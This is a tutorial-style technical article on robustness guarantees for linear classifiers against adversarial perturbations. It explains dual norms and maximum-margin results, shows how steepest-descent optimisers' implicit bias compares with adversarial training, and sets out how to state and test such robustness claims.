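# Testing adversarial robustness guarantees that come from the optimiser instead of adversarial training

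## Attacks, margins and the bias of optimisers

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a digit to a picture of a handwritten number. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that such changes can sharply reduce the accuracy of even very simple classifiers. Their logistic regression, a model that only adds up weighted pixel values, told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction favoured the wrong answer, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much.

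A classifier's robustness depends on which changes an attacker may make to its input, so any claim of robustness has to name this set of allowed changes, called the perturbation set. It usually contains every change whose size, measured by a norm, is at most some number ε. The three norms that matter here are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single feature; the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line length of the change; and the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all features.

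An input with two features can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper. The inputs that an ℓ∞ attacker can reach form a square around the dot, those an ℓ2 attacker can reach form a disc, and those an ℓ1 attacker can reach form a diamond. At equal ε, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the square. On an image, an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, whereas an ℓ1 attacker can make changes that total up to ε, either spread across many pixels or concentrated on one. A value of ε can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is also stated.

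### Training on attacked inputs

The usual defence is adversarial training. Standard training looks for the parameters that give the smallest average loss on the unmodified data, where the loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. Adversarial training swaps each training input for the worst version of it inside the perturbation set:

minimise, over the parameters, the average over training pairs (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

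Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on attacked inputs, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) bases its method on the min-max form above. The method approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps to raise the loss and moves the input back into the perturbation set after each one. It then performs an ordinary training update on the attacked inputs.

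The inner search makes adversarial training slow. With K search steps, it takes roughly K times as long as ordinary training, according to Johnson and Rim's *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026). This is a rule of thumb, and the measured slowdown can be smaller. For a ResNet-50 image network on a single graphics card, *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 19.25 seconds for one pass through the data under standard training and 123.85 seconds under adversarial training with 20 search steps, which is about 6.4 times as long.

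Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with conventionally trained ones. The robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points below that of conventional models of the same or a similar architecture in the comparison for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 per colour value. The most robust model in this comparison classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked images correctly.

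A less obvious drawback of adversarial training is that the practitioner has to choose ε before training starts. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, point out that ε = 0 gives standard training, while a large enough ε produces a classifier that gives every input the most frequent label. The best value lies between these extremes, and finding it requires training several models.

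### A proof or a list of failed attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under the worst allowed perturbation. The 75.28% above is an estimate from AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. An untried attack might succeed on more images, so the true figure can be lower but not higher. Robustness measured only against the attacks tried so far is called empirical robustness.

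A certificate is a radius computed for a given input, together with a proof that no perturbation smaller than that radius changes the model's prediction for that input. Better attacks cannot overturn the proof, but an attacker can still succeed with perturbations it does not cover.

A model's accuracy under attack can greatly overstate its robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without certificates from a single machine-learning conference, all of them claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial perturbations exist. Attackers use the gradient to decide how to change the input, and these defences made it useless, for instance by adding randomness or operations that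 have no derivative. Athalye and colleagues worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using only perturbations that the original claims allowed. Four of the broken defences, all tested on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, compared with 47% for adversarial training at the same limit.

They ran adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence and limited only by the perturbation set. A weaker attack may fail only because the attacker didn't know enough about the defence. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful method is enough to break a defence, but a defender has to show that no method can succeed. Showing this is very hard for most neural networks, but for linear classifiers it takes a few lines of algebra.

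### The worst perturbation of a linear score

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b. The vector w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant called the intercept. The classifier answers +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The true label y is also +1 or −1, so the answer is right exactly when y·f(x) is positive.

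How far an attacker with budget ε can push y·f(x) down depends on the dual norm ‖w‖∗. This is the largest value that w·u can take when u is any vector of size at most one in the attacker's norm, so it measures how far a perturbation of size one can move the score.

1. After a perturbation δ, the quantity that decides correctness is y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) + y(w·δ). The attacker controls only the last term.
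2. Write δ = εu, with u of size at most one. The last term becomes ε·y(w·u).
3. Whenever u fits inside the perturbation set of size one, −u fits too. The sign of the label therefore makes no difference, and the most negative value of y(w·u) is minus the largest value of w·u.
4. That largest value is ‖w‖∗, so the worst case is y·f(x) − ε‖w‖∗.

This result is exact. A vector u always attains the maximum, so some perturbation lowers the score by ε‖w‖∗ and none lowers it further.

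Take weights w = (3, −4), no intercept, and the input x = (2, 1) with label +1. The score is 6 − 4 = 2. Let ε be 0.1.

An ℓ∞ attacker moves each feature by 0.1 in the harmful direction, which gives δ = (−0.1, 0.1) and lowers the score by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. This is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is 7. An ℓ2 attacker does best by moving directly against the weight vector, with δ = (−0.06, 0.08), and lowers the score by 0.5, which is ε times the ℓ2 norm of 5. An ℓ1 attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation on the feature with the largest weight, with δ = (0, 0.1), and lowers the score by 0.4, which is ε times the ℓ∞ norm of 4. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is dual to itself.

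The ℓ∞ case explains the result for the 3s and 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the damage grows with the number of features even when no single feature changes by more than ε. Each digit image in their dataset has 784 pixels. If the weights had an average magnitude of 0.1, their ℓ1 norm would be 78.4, and an attack with ε = 0.25 would move the score by 19.6.

### The largest margin and the smallest weights

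Suppose that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that at least one linear classifier labels every training point correctly. Faghri and colleagues identify the most robust such classifier using a lemma from *Robust Optimization*, the 2009 book by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski.

By the formula above, a classifier keeps every training point correct under all perturbations of size ε exactly when yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > ε‖w‖∗ for every training point i. Divide both sides by ‖w‖∗. The condition now reads that ε must be smaller than the minimum over i of

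yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) / ‖w‖∗

and this minimum is the margin: the distance, in the attacker's norm, from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. (Faghri and colleagues print the plain norm of w at one place where the derivation needs the dual norm.) The maximally robust classifier, which tolerates the largest possible ε on the training points, is therefore the classifier with the largest margin.

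Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes every score but no prediction, so we can choose the scale that makes the smallest yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) equal to 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖∗, so maximising it means minimising ‖w‖∗. The same classifier therefore tolerates the largest ε, has the largest margin, and has the weights with the smallest dual norm subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training point.

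Two data points are enough to illustrate this. Let (2, 1) have label +1 and (−2, −1) have label −1. All four weight vectors below classify both points correctly with b = 0. The other columns give the margin in each norm, and both points stay correctly classified under any perturbation smaller than that margin.

| Weights | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
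| (1/2, 0) | **2.00** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (2/5, 1/5) | 1.67 | **2.24** | 2.50 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1.50 | 2.12 | **3.00** |

The figures in bold are the best that any linear classifier can achieve on these data. No row is best in every column, so "the most robust classifier" is incomplete unless the type of attack is specified, just as ε is incomplete without a norm. The weights (1/2, 0) ignore the second feature, which is the best choice against an attacker who can change both features at once, but the worst of the lower three rows against an attacker whose total change across the features is limited.

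The lemma only ranks classifiers on the training points, so the largest margin may still be small. If two training points with opposite labels nearly coincide, even the maximally robust classifier will be fragile.

### Which separator an optimiser reaches

The training loss hardly distinguishes between these rows. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that when the data have more features than training points and some linear classifier fits them, infinitely many directions of w fit them. The loss also depends on the scale of the weights. Under the exponential loss, which is e to the power −y·f(x) for each point, the weights (2/5, 1/5) give a loss of about 0.37 per point, twice those weights give 0.14, and ten times those weights give less than 0.0001. Any separator can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes if its weights grow enough, but no finite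 weights reach zero. During training the weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can settle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes late training as a growing norm and a slowly rotating direction.

The final direction depends on the optimiser. Implicit bias is an optimiser's tendency to reach one solution among the many that fit the training data, even though no term in the loss selects it. Soudry and colleagues established the best-known case in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), showing that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the separator with the largest ℓ2 margin. They stressed that this bias is specific to gradient descent and that other optimisers have different biases.

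Steepest descent is a family of optimisers for which theory can say what the other biases are. Every member takes the best step of a given size, and the members differ in the norm that measures the size. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) describes the step in two parts: a direction of norm one that lines up as well as possible with the downhill side of the loss, and a length equal to the dual norm of the gradient. In symbols, the step is the vector v that minimises ∇L(w)·v + ½‖v‖², and the optimiser adds η·v to the weights, where η is the step size. For three norms the step has a simple form:

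- Gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm. It steps along −∇L(w).
- Sign gradient descent uses the ℓ∞ norm. It moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its partial derivative, and the common amount is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.
- Coordinate descent uses the ℓ1 norm. It changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative and leaves the others alone.

On the two-point dataset, with weights starting at (0, 0) and the exponential loss summed over both points, the gradient is (−4, −2). Before multiplication by η, gradient descent steps by (4, 2), sign gradient descent by (6, 6) and coordinate descent by (4, 0). These are the directions of the last three weight vectors in the table: (2/5, 1/5), (1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 0). Both training points contribute gradients in the same direction, so the direction of the total gradient never changes and each optimiser keeps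 moving in its initial direction. On real data, the direction drifts during training.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that the drift ends in the right place. Their theorem concerns steepest descent in any norm ‖·‖, on any linearly separable dataset, for a linear model without an intercept, under the exponential loss and from any starting weights. As the number of steps goes to infinity,

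the minimum over i of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖ converges to the largest value that any w can achieve.

The ratio converges to its maximum, but the direction of the weights is only guaranteed to converge if a single direction achieves that maximum. For example, with the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), all non-negative weights that sum to one achieve the maximum ratio for coordinate descent.

The step size must stay below some fixed finite number and must not exceed 1/(B²L(w)), where L(w) is the current loss and B is the largest dual norm of any training input. As printed, the theorem requires only the larger of these two limits, but the proof uses both, so it is safer to apply the smaller one. For gradient descent on the two-point dataset, B² is 5 and the initial loss is 2, so the second limit is 0.1 at the first step and rises as the loss falls.

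The proof compares how fast the smallest score and the norm of the weights grow. Let γ be the largest achievable ratio of the first to the second. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the dual norm of the gradient is always at least γ times the loss. A step of size η increases the norm of the weights by at most η‖∇L‖∗ and increases −log L by at least γ·η‖∇L‖∗, apart from corrections whose total stays finite. Every score yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is at least −log L, so in the long run the smallest score grows at least γ times as fast as the norm of the weights. Since no classifier has a ratio above γ, the ratio converges to γ. This result holds in the limit, and convergence can be very slow.

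The result fails without several of its conditions. Under the squared loss, steepest descent in a general norm can reach different solutions depending on the step size, and Gunasekar and colleagues found no useful description of which one it reaches. Coordinate descent can take unboundedly long steps and miss the maximum-margin direction if it uses exact line search, which picks the step size that lowers the loss most. The model also has no intercept. The standard remedy is to add a constant feature to every input, but the intercept then counts towards the norm of the weights. The exponential loss is less of a restriction, since Gunasekar and colleagues expect their results to extend to the logistic loss and others with a similar tail.

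Popular optimisers outside the family need their own analysis. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the limit direction of AdaGrad, which rescales each weight's step by its past gradients, can depend on the starting point and the step size. For Adam, the default choice for many neural networks, the limit direction depends on a small constant that programmers add to avoid division by zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reports from earlier work that Adam with a fixed positive constant approaches the same separator as gradient descent. Without the constant, according to the same paper, it maximises the ratio whose denominator is the ℓ∞ norm of the weights, as sign gradient descent does. Anyone relying on an optimiser's bias therefore needs to know these settings.

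The margin in the theorem is the score divided by the norm of the weights, measured in the norm in which the optimiser takes its steps. The margin against an attacker uses the dual of the attacker's norm instead, so the two margins match when the optimiser's norm is dual to the attacker's. This pairing is easy to get backwards. Sign gradient descent steps in ℓ∞ and ends with the smallest ℓ∞ weights for a given score, so it maximises the margin against ℓ1 perturbations. Faghri and colleagues combined the theorem with the lemma in this way and concluded that standard training can yield a maximally robust linear classifier.

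## The claim to be tested and its original evidence

Faghri and colleagues state the combined result as their Corollary 1. It covers linear models trained by steepest descent in any norm on any linearly separable dataset, under the conditions of the theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues. The weights of such a model converge in direction to a classifier that is maximally robust to perturbations measured in the dual norm. The proof consists of combining that theorem with the lemma from robust optimisation.

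| Optimiser | Norm of its steps | Attack to which it becomes maximally robust | Penalty with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign gradient descent | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ norm of the weights |
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | ℓ2 norm of the weights |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 norm of the weights |

The last column belongs to Corollary 3, explained below.

Papers on optimisers usually name a margin after the norm of the weights. *Watch Your Step* (2026), for example, describes sign gradient descent as biased towards the ℓ∞ margin, which is the margin against ℓ1 attacks. A robustness claim should therefore name the norm of the perturbation and mention the optimiser's norm only in the explanation.

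Corollary 1 is also worded a little too strongly, since the weights need not converge in direction when several directions tie for the best margin. The ε that the classifier tolerates still converges to the best value, so a more careful corollary would claim only that.

The missing intercept is a more practical problem. Faghri and colleagues suggest adding a constant feature to every input, or subtracting the mean of the inputs before training. Neither repair always works. Suppose (1, 2) has label +1 and (1, 0) has label −1. The best separator against ℓ2 attacks is the horizontal line halfway between the points, which tolerates every perturbation smaller than 1. With a constant feature added, gradient descent favours a small intercept as well as small weights. It converges to the direction w = (−1/2, 1) with intercept −1/2, which tolerates only perturbations smaller than about 0.89. Subtracting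 the mean restores the tolerance to 1 in this example, but it fails for three inputs with a single feature, 0 with label −1 and 2 and 10 with label +1. Their mean is 4, so subtraction moves them to −4, −2 and 6, which no classifier without an intercept can separate.

### Robustness from a vanishing penalty

Corollary 3 obtains the same classifiers through explicit regularisation instead of the optimiser's bias. It adds a penalty λ‖w‖ to the training loss, where λ is a positive constant. As λ shrinks towards zero, the direction of the weights that minimise this penalised loss converges to a classifier that is maximally robust to perturbations in the dual norm. Every separator can bring the training loss close to zero if its weights grow, but one with a larger margin needs smaller weights to do so, so even a tiny penalty favours it. When the penalised problem has a single solution, every optimiser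 that solves it finds the same classifier.

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved the underlying theorem for ℓp norms with p ≥ 1 in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*. Faghri and colleagues observe that the proof needs only the convexity of the norm, and they extend it to every norm. Their version requires only that the loss be non-increasing in the score, and leaves out Rosset and colleagues' condition that it vanish fast enough. For a loss that never reaches zero, the condition is that, for any fraction a between 0 and 1, the loss at score (1 − a)t divided by the loss at score t grows without bound as t grows. The exponential loss meets this condition because the ratio is e^(at), but the loss 1/t does not, because its ratio stays at 1/(1 − a). The logistic loss also meets it, and the hinge loss of support vector machines meets a version for losses that reach zero.

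A small example shows why the speed matters. Suppose the training set has one point with label +1 at (1, 0) and eight identical points with label −1 at (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) has the largest ℓ2 margin, 0.71, and the number of copies does not affect this. With the loss 1/t and an ℓ2 penalty of strength λ, however, the copies count eight times in the loss, so the best weights point along (1, 2) for every λ, with a margin of only 0.45. With the exponential loss, the copies also raise the second weight, but by less than 2.1 for every λ. Both weights grow without limit as λ shrinks to zero, so this difference becomes negligible relative to them and the direction approaches (1, 1).

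Unlike adversarial training, the penalty does not require knowing the best ε beforehand, since making λ small is enough.

### How adversarial training can miss the same classifier

Faghri and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fail to find a maximally robust classifier even when the practitioner knows the right ε, because it minimises the average loss over the training points, while maximal robustness requires every training point to stay correctly classified under perturbation.

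Suppose there are 100 training points and the loss is exponential. Classifier A gets every point right under attack, with a worst-case score of only 0.1 on each, so its average loss is 0.90. Classifier B has a worst-case score of 3 on 99 points and −1 on the last, which it gets wrong under attack, and its average loss is 0.08. B is far better by the objective of adversarial training, even though an attacker can fool B on one training point and A on none.

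The argument assumes that no available classifier brings the worst-case loss to zero. That holds for a model whose scores cannot grow freely, but not for an unpenalised linear model, whose weights can grow. Multiplying A's weights by 100 raises its worst-case scores to 10 and cuts its loss to less than 0.0001, well below B's. The difficulty in the linear case is instead that, if ε is below the best achievable value, scaling up the weights of any classifier that withstands ε brings its worst-case loss as close to zero as one likes. The loss therefore does not distinguish between these classifiers, and the optimiser's bias again determines which one training finds.

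*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* proves how it decides. With the exponential loss and infinitesimally small steps, adversarial training by steepest descent approaches the direction of the smallest weights, in the optimiser's own norm, that keep every attacked training point at a score of at least 1. On the two-point dataset, gradient descent against an ℓ∞ attacker gives the following:

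- With ε = 0, which is standard training, the direction is (2, 1) and the classifier tolerates 1.67.
- With ε = 0.5, the direction is (3, 1) and the classifier tolerates 1.75.
- With any ε from 1 up to, but not including, 2, the direction is (1, 0) and the classifier tolerates 2.00, the best possible value.

Coordinate descent reaches (1, 0) for every ε in this range, including zero. Adversarial training thus corrects a mismatch between optimiser and attack if ε is large enough, but doesn't change the solution when the two already match.

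Faghri and colleagues stress that the right optimiser gives maximal robustness with no additional computation. In deep networks, adversarial training is slow because every step includes a search for an attack. For a linear model, a formula gives the worst perturbation, so a step of adversarial training takes hardly more computation than an ordinary one. In the linear case, the right optimiser therefore saves computation mainly by removing the need to train several models to find ε.

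### The experiments on linear models

Faghri and colleagues tested the corollaries on artificial data. They drew inputs with d = 100 features from a standard normal distribution and labelled each one by the sign of its score under a randomly drawn weight vector. This makes the data separable, and because the labelling rule has no intercept, the difficulty with the intercept does not arise. They varied the number of training points n from 100 down to about three, so that d/n took the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They trained for 10,000 steps and averaged every result over three random seeds.

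The comparison covered coordinate descent, sign gradient descent, gradient descent with line search, and the three penalties. The team tuned every method, trying 19 step sizes between 0.00001 and 50 and 15 values of λ between 0.0000001 and 10. For the penalties they used proximal gradient methods, which work even at points where the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms have no gradient.

Two other methods served as references. The first used CVXPY, a convex optimisation library, to find the weights with the smallest norm. This is a convex problem that CVXPY can solve directly for datasets this small, and the solution gives the largest ε that any linear classifier can tolerate. The second was adversarial training, which received the ideal attack direction for each norm and this largest ε, which practitioners would not normally know in advance.

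For each trained model, Faghri and colleagues measured the largest ε at which the model still classified every training point correctly. In their main plots, they attacked the points at a range of ε values and took the largest one that caused no error, as researchers do with nonlinear models. In a second set of plots, they computed the margin, which gives this ε exactly. The first method would give too high a value if the attack were weak, and too low a value if the ε values were too widely spaced.

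The results matched the theory. Against each type of attack, one optimiser and one penalty found a maximally robust classifier, and these were the pairs listed in the table above. (One sentence in the paper's experimental section mistakenly attributes ℓ2 robustness to coordinate descent, but under Corollary 1 it comes from gradient descent. The sentence is correct in Faghri's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, which reprints the work.) Adversarial training with the best ε converged to the same solution. In the plots for ℓ∞ attacks, it did so only with that value, while the penalty needed only a small λ.

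The differences between the methods grew with d/n, because having fewer training points leaves more separators for the optimiser to choose from. In the extreme case of a single training point with 100 standard normal features, coordinate descent puts all its weight on the largest feature and typically tolerates an ℓ∞ perturbation of about 2.7. Gradient descent tolerates about 1.25 and sign gradient descent about 0.8.

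Small gaps remained between theory and measurement:

- Coordinate descent fell slightly short of the solver's result. Faghri and colleagues blame the limited number of steps, and note that coordinate descent approaches its solution more slowly than gradient descent does.
- The ℓ1 penalty also fell slightly short. The theory needs an infinitesimal λ, and numerical errors prevented training with very small values.
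- A two-layer linear convolutional network, which the theory pairs with a different perturbation set, came close to its predicted solution but did not reach it.

These experiments are good evidence that the corollaries are right and that 10,000 well-tuned steps can come close to the limit. They are much weaker evidence about practical use, because the labels contained no noise, the true rule was linear, and the largest dataset had 100 points. All measurements were on the training points, and the paper states that it did not explore standard generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data. The analysis in the thesis covers only two classes, although Faghri expects it to extend to more. The solution may take many iterations to find, and the thesis does not analyse how many. Faghri also does not claim that such guarantees are sufficient for any given model, task or domain.

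### Stating the claim so that a test can refute it

Corollary 1 describes a limit that no training run reaches, and the deployed weights that an attacker faces can be far from it. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, the margin of gradient descent approaches its best value at a rate of 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. At that rate, going from 10,000 steps to a million closes only a third of the remaining gap. Normalised gradient descent, which divides each step by the length of the gradient, improves the rate to 1/t. Line search also allows longer steps as the gradient shrinks, which may be why gradient descent did so well in the experiments.

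*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* attributes part of the vulnerability of ordinary models to incomplete convergence. It shows that, in logistic regression, training can converge very slowly or not at all in directions that lead away from the region where the data lie. In its experiments, training for longer or with second-order optimisers, which also use the curvature of the loss, made models significantly more robust without adversarial training.

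A usable claim therefore has to specify which weights it is about, along with the perturbation set, the inputs and the training conditions. Here is a model statement, with invented numbers:

Full-batch gradient descent on the exponential loss, with step sizes within the theorem's limits, trained a linear classifier without an intercept on these 50 points. After 10,000 steps, its weights classify all 50 points correctly under every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 1.90. The largest bound that any linear classifier without an intercept can achieve on these points is 2.00.

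Each sentence could turn out to be false. The first would be false if the training records showed that the step size was too large or that the loss was a different one. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.8 that changes the answer on one of the 50 points would refute the second, and a classifier that tolerates 2.1 would refute the third. An ℓ∞ attack that changes each of 100 features by 0.5 would refute none of them, because its ℓ2 norm is 5. An error on a new input would not refute any of them either.

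The second sentence does not depend on the first, because the margin formula proves it for the saved weights, however they were produced. The optimiser's implicit bias explains only why 1.90 is close to 2.00.

The limit version of this claim would be that the tolerated ε converges to 2.00 as the number of steps goes to infinity. No attack can refute it, since any shortfall after a finite number of steps might still disappear with more steps. It rests on the proof, so a tester can only check whether the proof's conditions hold.

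Those conditions need to include more than the optimiser's name, because seemingly minor settings can change the result. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) compares Adam on the full dataset with Adam on one example at a time. The full-batch version favours the solution that sign gradient descent reaches, but the paper constructs datasets on which the one-at-a-time version provably converges to the solution of gradient descent. On those datasets, changing the batch size would therefore give a model maximal ℓ2 robustness instead of maximal ℓ1 robustness. Signum, which is sign gradient descent with momentum, reaches the same solution at any batch size. According to *Watch Your Step*, Adam's learning rate schedule also matters.

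Unlike the model statement, a claim such as "our optimiser makes the model inherently robust to adversarial attacks" does not state the limits within which it should hold. If an attack succeeds, whoever made the claim can reply that the perturbation was too large, that it was measured in the wrong norm, that the input was unusual, or that training should have gone on for longer. Any of these replies could be fair if the claim had set the corresponding limit in advance. Without those limits, every successful attack can be explained away, so no test can refute the claim.

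## Checking that training reached the robust solution

In the model statement above, the classifier had a tolerance of 1.90 after 10,000 steps of gradient descent, and the best possible value was 2.00. Under gradient descent, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it means squaring t. The tolerance would reach 1.95 after 10^8 steps and 1.99 after 10^40. A finite run therefore usually stops short of the limit in the theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues, and a tester has to measure the remaining gap.

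### Why the margin grows so slowly

The gradient shrinks along with the loss. Take a single training point with score s under the exponential loss. The gradient raises the score at a rate proportional to e^(−s), so each further unit of score takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before, and after t steps the score is roughly ln t. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* proves that the whole weight vector grows in the same way:

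w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the vector with the smallest ℓ2 norm that gives every training point a score of at least 1, so it points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, but it usually points in a different direction and never disappears. Its relative effect shrinks only because ŵ ln t grows. The margin gap therefore falls as 1/ln t, while the loss falls as 1/t.

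The dataset with one point at (1, 0) and eight copies of a point at (0, −1) shows this exactly. Let t now stand for the number of steps times the step size. With very small steps, gradient descent on the exponential loss, starting from zero, gives the weights ln(1 + t) and ln(1 + 8t). The best direction has equal weights, but the eight copies put the second weight permanently ahead by about ln 8, or 2.08.

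| t | Loss | Weights | ℓ2 margin | Share of the best margin (0.707) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 0.02 | (4.6, 6.7) | 0.568 | 80.3% |
| 10^4 | 0.0002 | (9.2, 11.3) | 0.632 | 89.4% |
| 10^8 | 0.00000002 | (18.4, 20.5) | 0.668 | 94.5% |

The loss falls by a factor of 10,000 between the last two rows, but the gap only about halves. Reaching 99% of the best margin would require t to be about 10^45.

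Starting weights also matter in a finite run, although they don't affect the limit. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Rajput and colleagues, 2019) uses a training set of one point, (1, 0), labelled +1. Gradient descent never changes the second weight, because the second feature is zero. With the logistic loss and a step size of 1, a run that starts at (0, 1) reaches 90% of the best margin in nine steps. A run that starts at (0, 10) needs more than 900 million, because the first weight has to grow to 20.6 and is never larger than ln(t + 1) after t steps. Charles and colleagues also prove that adversarial training with gradient steps needs only polynomially many steps to reach a given margin below the best.

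Loss curves are a poor guide to when to stop training. As the weights grow, so does the loss on each validation point that the model still gets wrong, so the total validation loss can rise even while the model makes fewer mistakes. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* describes a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 whose validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Stopping the training of a linear model when its validation loss starts to rise may mean stopping long before the margin is close to its best value.

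### Faster methods

Dividing each step by the current loss removes the cause of the delay. Under the exponential loss, the gradient's length stays within constant factors of the loss, so the divided steps no longer shrink. The weights then grow in proportion to t instead of ln t, and the remainder's share of them falls as 1/t. On the dataset with eight copies, training this way reaches 99% of the best margin after 209 steps of size 1.

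Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a convergence rate of ln t/√t for step sizes that grow as the gradient vanishes, and later work improved this to 1/t. Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021), in *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*, added a special form of momentum and reached 1/t², up to a logarithmic factor. Their bound has explicit constants. For 50 training points of length at most 1 and a best possible margin of 0.1, it guarantees a margin of at least 0.097 after 1,000 steps. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) presents an even faster method.

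These rates concern the ℓ2 margin. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) lists rates for steepest descent in other norms when the step length follows a fixed schedule. The gap falls as ln t/√t if the step length shrinks as 1/√t, but only as 1/ln t if it shrinks as 1/t, so the schedule alone can bring back the slow rate.

### The margin ratio

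A tester can measure the shortfall of a linear model in four steps:

1. Test whether the data are separable. A trained model with no training errors settles the question. If the model makes errors, ask a linear-programming solver for any w and b that satisfy yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training point. Such values exist exactly when the data are separable.
2. Find the best possible margin. Under the same constraints, let a convex solver minimise the ℓ1 norm of w for a claim about ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks, or the ℓ∞ norm for ℓ1 attacks. The best margin is 1 divided by the smallest norm it finds.
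3. Compute the margin of the saved model, which is its smallest yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) divided by the same norm of its weights.
4. Divide the model's margin by the best margin, and report the ratio together with both margins. A ratio of 0.99 is worth little if the best margin is tiny.

If the model has no intercept, the solver must also leave out b. If the training set had a constant feature, two ratios are useful. In the earlier example with the points (1, 2) and (1, 0), gradient descent approached a tolerance of 0.89, although the best classifier tolerates 1. A solver that minimises the norm of w alone therefore gives a ratio of 0.89, which is the robustness the user gets as a fraction of the best possible. If the norm includes the intercept in both the solver's problem and the model's margin, the ratio approaches 1, because the optimiser did converge to the solution the theory predicts.

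Solvers can fail, so an independent upper bound on the best margin is useful. For a model without an intercept, the bound comes from a weighted average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, with non-negative weights qᵢ that add up to one. A classifier's smallest score is at most the weighted average of its scores, so no margin can exceed the size of this averaged vector in the attacker's norm. In the two-point dataset, both vectors yᵢxᵢ are (2, 1), so every average is too. Its size is 2.00 in the ℓ∞ norm, 2.24 in the ℓ2 norm and 3.00 in the ℓ1 norm, which are the best margins in the earlier table. If an average is zero, no classifier without an intercept separates the data. For example, the inputs −4, −2 and 6 with labels −1, 1 and 1 give yᵢxᵢ values of 4, −2 and 6, which average to zero with weights 1/3, 2/3 and 0.

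The gradient computed in training already provides suitable weights. Under the exponential loss, the gradient divided by the loss is minus such an average, with most of the weight on the points with the smallest scores. The size of the gradient in the attacker's norm, divided by the loss, is therefore an upper bound on the best margin. On the dataset with eight copies, this bound is 0.7071 at t = 10^4, which agrees with the true best margin to four digits. A tester could get the ratio of 89.4% from the training log and the saved model weights, without a solver. For the logistic loss, *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* uses the same inequality with the average steepness of the loss at the training points in place of the loss.

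For datasets too large for a solver, the method by Ji and colleagues also gives upper and lower bounds on the square of the best ℓ2 margin, whether or not the data are separable. With 50 non-separable points of length at most 1, the upper bound after 1,000 steps shows that no classifier has a margin above 0.0056.

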